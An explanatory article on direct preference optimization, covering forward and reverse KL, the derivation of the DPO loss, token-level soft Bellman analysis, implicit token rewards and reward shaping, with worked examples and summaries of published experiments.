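# Token-level KL control and per-token weighting in direct preference optimization

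## Background: preference pairs, the reference model and beta

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard method for turning a text predictor into a chat assistant. In RLHF's three phases, engineers fine-tune a model on good example answers, fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO instead trains the language model directly on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss.

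Both methods keep the model close to a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by the first phase. A coefficient, beta, sets how strongly they do this. Beta is a single number for the whole response, regardless of its length or which of its words matter.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline, and the rejected one amounts to "tell them you were busy". The label covers each answer as a whole and doesn't mark which words made the rejected one worse, so a method that treats tokens differently has to get that information elsewhere.

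### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word ("learning" may be one token, or "learn" plus "-ing"), and a model such as Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At each step, the model takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response tokens written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one and appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats until the routine picks an end marker.

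The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model (the letter stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule of behaviour), $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If a model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.08. Its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.22, or about −2.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

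### Forward and reverse KL

To hold one model near another, one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

KL divergence is an average over its first distribution, so the order matters. Forward KL is KL(reference || trained model) and reverse KL is KL(trained model || reference). For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the reference model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the trained model 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

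| Token | Reference | Trained | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1682 | 0.2355 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1216 | −0.0811 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1386 | −0.0693 |
| Sum (nats) | | | 0.092 | 0.085 |

The two sums are close because the trained model has not moved far from the reference. They differ more when a token loses nearly all its probability. If training cuts the probability of C to 0.01 and gives the difference to A, forward KL rises to about 0.49 and reverse KL only to 0.25. If the probability of C falls to zero, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is only about 0.29.

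Forward KL thus penalizes a model for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference, while reverse KL penalizes it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference. If the reference gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, and the trained model raises the third to 0.2 and lowers the second to 0.3, reverse KL is about 0.45 and forward KL about 0.21.

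The literature calls forward KL "mass-covering" or "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", since a model under reverse KL can concentrate on a few answers and incur only a bounded penalty. Which one is better depends on the task. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on reasoning models, notes that matching a target distribution by forward KL can help diversity but often leaves probability on poor answers. In the mathematics experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more spread out than mathematics needs. Usage varies, so the order of the arguments is worth checking in each paper. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, call KL(trained model || reference) "forward".

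### The objective behind RLHF and DPO

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective. Find the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The penalty is a reverse KL, over whole responses.

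Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so a language model that moves too far from that text will produce low-quality answers with high scores. Second, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The second reason is a little at odds with the mode-seeking character of reverse KL. A reverse KL penalty preserves more diversity than no penalty, but the three-token example shows that a model can abandon an option and incur only a small penalty. Gaining reward also requires some divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model, so doubling the gain requires about four times the divergence.

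The objective has an exact solution if one allows any distribution over responses:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

To see why, we can write the objective for each prompt in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the trained model, and the KL reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

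So the best model is the reference model reweighted by reward, and a smaller beta makes the reweighting sharper. With beta at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^2$, about 7. With beta at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

Nobody can compute the partition function $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{500}$ responses of a hundred tokens.

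### From preferences to the DPO loss

DPO gets round the partition function with the help of the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It links rewards to choices: the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward gap of 2.2 gives about 0.9. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

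Now take the logarithm of the optimal policy, solve for the reward, and subtract one response from the other:

$$\begin{aligned}
r(x,y)&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\\
r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\\
&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}
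\end{aligned}$$

The partition function cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Two different prompts, or two different prefixes, would leave two different constants behind. Put the trained model in place of $\pi^*$, ask it to make the observed choices as likely as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

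At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model fits the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight, the model could degenerate.

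A smaller beta makes the model move further from the reference before the gradient from a preference pair fades. To predict the human choice with probability 0.9, the model needs a difference of 2.2 inside the sigmoid. The two log-ratios must then differ by 22 nats if beta is 0.1, but only by 4.4 nats if beta is 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarizing forum posts, and they did not tune the value much.

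The reference model also has to match the preference data. When no fine-tuned model was available, Rafailov et al. (2023) made one by training on the chosen responses alone, so that the answers in the pairs would not be too improbable under it.

This loss constrains the model less directly than the objective suggests. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model in the log-ratios. No term in the loss measures a KL divergence. The objective averages over responses that the trained model would write, while the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of two fixed responses per prompt. If both log-ratios fell by ten nats, the loss would stay the same. The derivation is exact at the optimum, provided that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data and model capacity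 to reach it. Short of the optimum, beta influences the KL divergence but does not determine it.

### Datasets and tests

Most experiments on DPO and its variants draw on the same few sources of preference pairs.

- IMDb sentiment starts from a collection of film reviews hosted at Stanford, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The model continues the first few words of a review and should sound positive. A sentiment classifier plays the part of the true reward, which lets researchers plot reward against divergence exactly.
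- Anthropic HH ("helpful and harmless") comes from Bai and colleagues and holds about 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model responses and a human choice. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks, and for harmlessness they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour.
- UltraFeedback has no human labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 instructions, drew four responses to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

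Three tests of chat quality recur as well, and in all three a strong language model acts as the judge.

- MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and the judge usually gives marks out of ten. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.
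- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and reports how often the judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Papers usually quote the length-controlled figure, a statistical estimate of the win rate if both answers had the same length.
- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 real user queries. The score is a win rate against an early GPT-4.

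AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for length because asking for longer answers can inflate them. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking for detailed rather than concise answers. With the correction, the range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. MT-Bench scores often don't distinguish similar models. Li and colleagues found that MT-Bench confidently separated only 22.6% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 87.4% for Arena-Hard, so a small MT-Bench gain for a new loss function may well be noise.

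The judge model also varies between papers. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO without a reference model, reported MT-Bench scores from two versions of GPT-4. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) used GPT-4o, and *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) used GPT-4.1 on all three tests to save money. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and comparisons between methods within a single paper are more trustworthy.

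### Text generation as a series of decisions

Token-level methods use terms from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts step by step and receives rewards. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain how these terms apply to text.

The state is the prefix, and the action is the choice of the next token. The Q-value of a token at a given prefix is the expected total reward if the model generates that token and then continues as usual. The value of a prefix is the average Q-value over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. The advantage of a token is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix.

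With the reference probabilities from before (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and Q-values of 1, 0 and 0.5, the value of the prefix is 0.6. The three advantages are 0.4, −0.6 and −0.1, so writing A is better than the model's average choice here and writing B is much worse.

The derivation of DPO treats a response as a single decision, where the prompt is the state, the entire response is the action, and the reward arrives once. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) pointed out that RLHF instead optimizes token by token, and they rederived DPO at the token level. The KL divergence between two models can also be computed at each token and summed along a given response, which gives the sequential KL. DPO applies the same beta to every token, even though a long response may contain a handful of tokens that decide whether people like it and hundreds that any competent model would write. What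 changes if training controls how close the model stays to the reference model separately for each token?

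## Why ordinary DPO already constrains tokens

The KL penalty behind DPO is already a sum of per-token penalties, and at the optimum, the same beta applies at every prefix. Token-level methods can therefore help only if training doesn't reach this optimum in practice, or if a single beta is the wrong target.

### The chain rule for KL

Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the log-ratio of two models on a whole response is the sum of its token log-ratios. The average over responses that the trained model writes is

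$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)
&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]\\
&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

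The second line follows because the KL at a given prefix is defined as the log-ratio averaged over the trained model's next token. The left side is the penalty in the RLHF objective, and the right side is the expected sequential KL.

In a toy example, a model writes two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. The reference model gives each option a probability of 0.5 at both steps. The trained model writes A with probability 0.807 and, after A, writes C with probability 0.881. After B, it still gives C and D equal probability. The next-token KL is 0.20 nats at the prompt, 0.33 after A and zero after B. Since the trained model reaches the prefix A 80.7% of the time, the KL over whole responses is 0.20 + 0.807 × 0.33, or about 0.47 nats.

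The sequential KL is 0.53 along a response that starts with A and 0.20 along one that starts with B. Only its average over the trained model's own responses equals the response-level KL. Averaging over the reference model's responses, half of which start with B, would give 0.37.

The identity also provides a better way to measure divergence. The usual method samples responses from the trained model and averages their log-ratios. This is correct on average but noisy, and the estimate can be negative even though KL divergence never is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replaced each token log-ratio with the exact next-token KL at the same prefix. Their estimator is also correct on average, but it is never negative and has equal or lower variance. On a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews,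 both methods gave a KL of 6.76, and the new estimator reduced the standard deviation with one sample from 0.16 to 0.11. They then trained models by reinforcement learning with each estimator. Of the models with the best reward for a given KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator.

### From token rewards to the DPO loss

*From r to Q*, by Rafailov and colleagues, starts by assuming that each token $a_t$ receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ at its prefix $s_t$, and that people choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model applied to the sum of the token rewards. RLHF with one score at the end is the special case in which every token but the last receives zero reward. The goal is still to maximize total reward minus beta times the KL, and by the chain rule the penalty is the same whether it is computed for the whole response or summed over tokens.

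The solution works backwards. At the last token there is no future to consider, so the problem is the one from the original DPO derivation with tokens in place of responses: the best policy reweights the reference by the exponential of reward over beta. One token earlier, the value of the next prefix joins the reward, and so on back to the prompt. The soft Bellman equation expresses this recursion:

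$$\begin{aligned}
Q^*(s_t,a_t)&=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})\\
V^*(s_t)&=\beta\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta\big)
\end{aligned}$$

A finished response has a value of zero. The equation is "soft" because $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, which approaches the true maximum as beta approaches zero. Unlike a plain Q-value, the Q-value here also includes the KL penalty.

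The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

where subtracting $V^*$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log\pi^*=Q^*-V^*$. Substitute this into the first Bellman equation and solve for the reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Now add up the rewards along a response. The value of every intermediate prefix appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

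$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)$$

Only the value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$, is left. The chosen and rejected responses share a prompt, so this value cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. The token log-ratios sum to the response's log-ratio, and replacing $\pi^*$ with the trained model gives the ordinary DPO loss.

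The value of the prompt is in fact equal to $\beta\log Z(x)$, so this is the same cancellation as in the original derivation. (*From r to Q* misprints the term as $-Z(x)$ where it restates the older argument.)

The toy model above is exactly optimal at a beta of 1 if the response "A C" has a reward of 2 and the other three responses have a reward of 0. At this beta, each token log-ratio is the token's reward plus the value after it minus the value before it.

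| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Token log-ratio | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.48 | 0.807 |
| B | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.193 |
| C after A | 2 | 1.43 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.881 |
| D after A | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | 0.119 |
| C or D after B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 each |

Token A has no reward of its own, but its probability rises because a response that starts with A can still receive the reward. The log-ratios of "A C" add up to 1.05, and those of each other response add up to −0.95. The difference of 2 equals the difference in reward.

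Beta here is a penalty per nat of divergence, the same at every prefix, and it doesn't cap the divergence. The optimal model diverges by 0.33 nats after A, where the next token matters, and not at all after B, where it doesn't. A uniform beta therefore produces uneven divergence even when training succeeds, so a few large token log-ratios among many small ones don't prove that training has gone wrong.

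### Where training falls short of the optimum

The chain rule requires responses sampled from the trained model, but DPO trains on fixed responses. It affects the model's behaviour at prefixes that don't appear in those responses only indirectly, through shared parameters.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO can leave the reverse KL unbounded. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model gives zero probability to the third. If DPO learns implicit rewards for the first two that are 0.01 too low, with β at 0.1, each gets about 10% less probability than it should. The missing probability goes to the third response, and the reverse KL becomes infinite because the reference gives that response no probability. RLHF avoids this if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, since the KL of its optimal policy is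 then at most 2R/β. Real language models give every response some probability, so their KL is finite, but it can still be very large.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly concludes that the DPO solution can be arbitrary for responses the data don't cover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses Song and colleagues' result to explain why PPO outperforms DPO when preference data lack diversity.

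Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, doubt that DPO training would necessarily produce the bad policy in that counterexample, but they found a different failure that occurs even with perfect coverage. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes a model that can represent any distribution over responses, and a real network has far too few parameters for that. If the model can't represent the true reward, DPO learns a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter that raises the probability of the first response while lowering that of the second. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best of the three, less likely. The average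 reward then falls below the reference model's. Their analysis uses a linear approximation that is accurate for large beta, so it is less informative about the small values common in practice.

Song and colleagues built HyPO (hybrid preference optimization) to see what happens when training includes the model's own samples. HyPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a reverse KL penalty, estimated on fresh responses from the model being trained. The researchers trained two sizes of the Pythia language model to summarize Reddit posts, with three runs for each setting, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

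| Model | Method | KL from reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 44.90 | 42.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 27.07 | 46.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 68.95 | 44.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 48.98 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so by the chain rule the DPO models diverged by at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token on average. By comparison, turning a fifty-fifty choice into a certainty produces a divergence of only 0.69 nats. The difference in win rate for the smaller model is within two standard deviations, but the fall in KL is much larger than the noise. Much of DPO's divergence in this experiment seems to have been unnecessary.

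Even on the responses in the data, the loss depends only on the sum of the token log-ratios. When beta is 0.1, for example, a prediction of 0.9 requires a gap of 22 nats. The loss is the same whether the model reaches that gap by raising the log-probabilities of 110 tokens in the chosen response by 0.2 nats each, or by changing only one token in the rejected response, making it less likely by a factor of $e^{22}$, about 3.6 billion.

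The loss gradient does not favour one of these solutions either. Within a response, DPO applies the same coefficient to every token's log-probability, and the network's parameters determine how far each one moves. *TIS-DPO* (2024), which proposes separate weights for tokens, objects that a chosen response can contain poor tokens, and DPO pushes up their probability along with the rest. A pair of responses that differ in one late token would isolate that token's contribution, but datasets such as UltraFeedback mostly pair answers from different models, and these answers tend to diverge early. With comparisons between all possible responses, the sums would determine every token log-ratio. They would still not determine the underlying token rewards, because reward shaping can move reward between successive tokens without changing the optimal policy.

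The tokens that contribute most to the sum also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward over a training run. The ranking of tokens gradually approached the final one, but the top 20% at earlier checkpoints had limited overlap with the top 20% at the end. A method that uses an early checkpoint to pick important tokens may therefore pick the wrong ones.

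Even if a model reaches the optimum, a single beta may also make that optimum the wrong target. It penalizes divergence equally in a stock phrase, a drug dosage and the word that makes an answer sound rude. A developer who wants to fix the tone without changing the facts would prefer a high beta on the dosage and a low one on the rude word. This is possible in theory, since the recursion above still works if beta varies by prefix, but ordinary DPO has no way to specify it.

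### Measurements of uneven token log-ratios

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied how beta affects single tokens in practice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b, on UltraFeedback with five values of beta. The table shows the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the ranking accuracy, the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

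| Beta | mistral-7b: score | mistral-7b: ranking | tulu-2-7b: score | tulu-2-7b: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 0.435 | 8.50 | 0.439 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 0.495 | 9.38 | 0.462 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 0.513 | 9.96 | 0.483 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 0.544 | 10.46 | 0.536 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 0.605 | 7.86 | 0.605 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 0.704 | degenerate output | 0.680 |

Both models scored best with a beta well below the usual 0.1. Lowering it further quickly reduced quality, even as ranking accuracy kept rising.

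Liu and colleagues computed the average token log-ratio for each token in the vocabulary of the mistral-7b models, using held-out UltraFeedback responses. Most tokens became somewhat less likely. Some decline is inevitable, because the average token log-ratio over the reference model's own next tokens equals minus the forward KL, as Rafailov and colleagues pointed out. But the changes were very uneven, with a small portion of tokens changing greatly in probability, and this portion grew as beta fell. Liu and colleagues illustrate the extremes with an average log-ratio of −10, which means that training cut a token's probability by a factor of about 22,000.

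The token that lost the most was the end-of-sequence token, which stops the response, so the average answer length rose by 75% with beta at 0.01. The reference model still limited length somewhat, since the best model trained without one in the loss wrote answers more than three and a half times as long as the original model's. Liu and colleagues concluded that a sequence-level KL constraint doesn't effectively prevent extreme differences at single tokens, and that these differences partly explain why DPO is so sensitive to beta.

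This evidence is limited because the token figures come from one 7B model and are averaged for each vocabulary item, which hides where in a response the change occurs. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 raised the model's margin at the first token of its answers from 3.785 to 4.071, and the number of confident hallucinations from 1,595 to 1,701 across 22,267 queries. That run used only 3,000 preference pairs and one epoch, so the model had less opportunity to drift.

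Sparse change also occurs outside DPO. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and found almost no divergence at the vast majority of tokens. In one training recipe, the large shifts were mostly at positions where the original model had spread its probability over several tokens. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a model that changes only the choices that matter. The size of the largest changes in Liu and colleagues' results is more worrying.

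For example, the DPO loss does not change if the log-probability of the end-of-sequence token falls equally in the chosen and rejected responses. Every complete response ends with exactly one such token, so the two changes cancel out.

A true reverse KL penalty would do little to stop this either. Suppose the reference model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.2, and training cuts it by a factor of 22,000 and distributes the difference among the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The reverse KL at that prefix is only 0.22 nats, while the forward KL is 1.8. By the chain rule, penalizing the reverse KL at each token on the model's own samples is the same as penalizing it over whole responses. A method that aims to prevent these extremes therefore needs a different kind of penalty, as well as one applied per token.

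## What the implicit token reward measures

DPO trains a model to write, but the result also provides a score for every token. Multiplying the token log-ratio by beta gives the implicit token reward:

$$\hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

With beta at 0.1, a token scores 0.23 if training made it ten times more likely and −0.23 if ten times less likely. Computing the score requires the two models but no token labels. That makes it a tempting way to find the tokens that matter, and several losses use it to set per-token weights.

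Researchers add up implicit token rewards to rank whole responses, and examine them individually to find the tokens that made a response good or bad. The DPO loss trains only the sum, so a model can rank responses well but locate those tokens poorly. An experiment on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Reward plus a change in value

If the trained model is the optimal policy, rearranging the reward equation from the previous section shows that the score is the token's own reward plus the change in the value of the prefix:

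$$\hat r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The score is what reinforcement learning calls an advantage. A token with no reward of its own can therefore score well, as A did in the toy model, and a token that completes a good answer scores little if the answer was already nearly certain to be good.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any language model is optimal for some token reward. A badly trained model's implicit token rewards therefore satisfy the equation too, but for a reward that nobody wanted. Whether these rewards reflect human preferences depends on the data and the training.

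### Potential-based shaping

Even a perfectly trained model would not determine a unique reward for each token, because of the reward shaping mentioned in the previous section.

To see how shaping works, suppose the toy model answers "What is 7 × 8?" in three tokens. It always starts with "=", then chooses between "5" and "6", and after "5" chooses between "6" and "4". The reference probabilities and beta are as before, and only "=56" earns the reward of 2. We could give the whole reward to the last digit. We could also give 2 to a correct first digit immediately, then take it back if the second digit is wrong.

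| Token | Reward on the last digit | Reward on the first digit | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "5" | 0 | 2 | 0.48 |
| "6" after "5" | 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "4" after "5" | 0 | −2 | −1.43 |
| "6" as first digit | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Any digit after that | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for "=56" | 2 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Total for "=54" | 0 | 0 | −0.95 |

All three columns have the same optimal model as in the previous section. In each column, the reward for "=56" is also 2 higher than for "=54", so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer "=56" 88% of the time. Comparisons between finished answers therefore can't distinguish the columns, however many are collected.

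The general rule is called potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, the potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The second column comes from the first by adding a potential of 2 after "=5" and 0 everywhere else. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that such a change does not affect the optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that it also does not affect preferences between responses to the same prompt. The implicit token reward uses the optimal value $V^*$ as the potential. Its totals are all lower by 0.95, the value of the prompt.

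The implicit reward is arguably the most useful of the three columns for finding mistakes. The "4" that makes "=54" wrong gets −1.43, a wrong first digit gets −0.95, and any token after a wrong first digit gets zero because it can't make the answer correct. But the size of the reward depends on what else the model might have written. The final "6" gets only 0.57, although it completes an answer worth 2, because the model was already likely to write it.

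### Credit assignment and beam search

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Pythia 2.8B, which they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. They computed the implicit reward of each token in pairs of summaries, one correct and one with errors they had inserted. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The altered summary gave the offer as $250,000 and called the job a management position.

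The scores singled out both errors and changed little on the other tokens. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, so the model had not marked down everything after "250k". In two other examples, the scores picked out an invented "busted knee" and an "iPhone" in a question about video cameras.

This is evidence about whether a model trained only on preferences between whole summaries can locate the decisive token. It is limited to three examples, with no count of how often the scores miss an error or flag a correct word. Rafailov and colleagues called the results qualitative and asked for a larger study.

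Their other experiment tested whether searching for a likely response amounts to searching for a good one. Ordinary search methods for text train a separate value function to judge unfinished responses. For an optimal model this is unnecessary, because the reward so far, including the reference term of the KL penalty, plus the value of the prefix reached equals the model's own log-probability up to a constant:

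$$\sum_{t=0}^{K}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]+V^*(s_{K+1})=\beta\sum_{t=0}^{K}\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_0)$$

Beam search applies this by keeping several of the most probable partial responses at each step. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on 256 prompts with models trained at three values of beta, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the human-preferred ones. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. One 20-beam summary went on to copy the post it was summarizing.

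The result concerns the ranking of partial and complete responses, since beam search doesn't use any token's score in isolation. It also doesn't isolate the implicit reward, because the search maximizes the trained model's log-probability, which includes the reference model's log-probability too. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO showed the same pattern as DPO, improving with two beams and getting worse with more, although it gained less. The decline with wider search looks like reward over-optimization, where a search finds responses that score highly because of errors in the score.

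### A dense reward for reinforcement learning

Zhong, Shan and colleagues, in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), put the scores to work in reinforcement learning. In standard RLHF, PPO receives the KL penalty at every token but the learned reward only at the last one. The algorithm then has to work out which of several hundred tokens earned it. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with DPO, and then gives PPO that model's implicit reward at every token:

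$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The DPO model $\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}$ stays fixed while PPO trains $\pi$. The last token also receives a score from an ordinary reward model, which helps prevent very long or very short responses.

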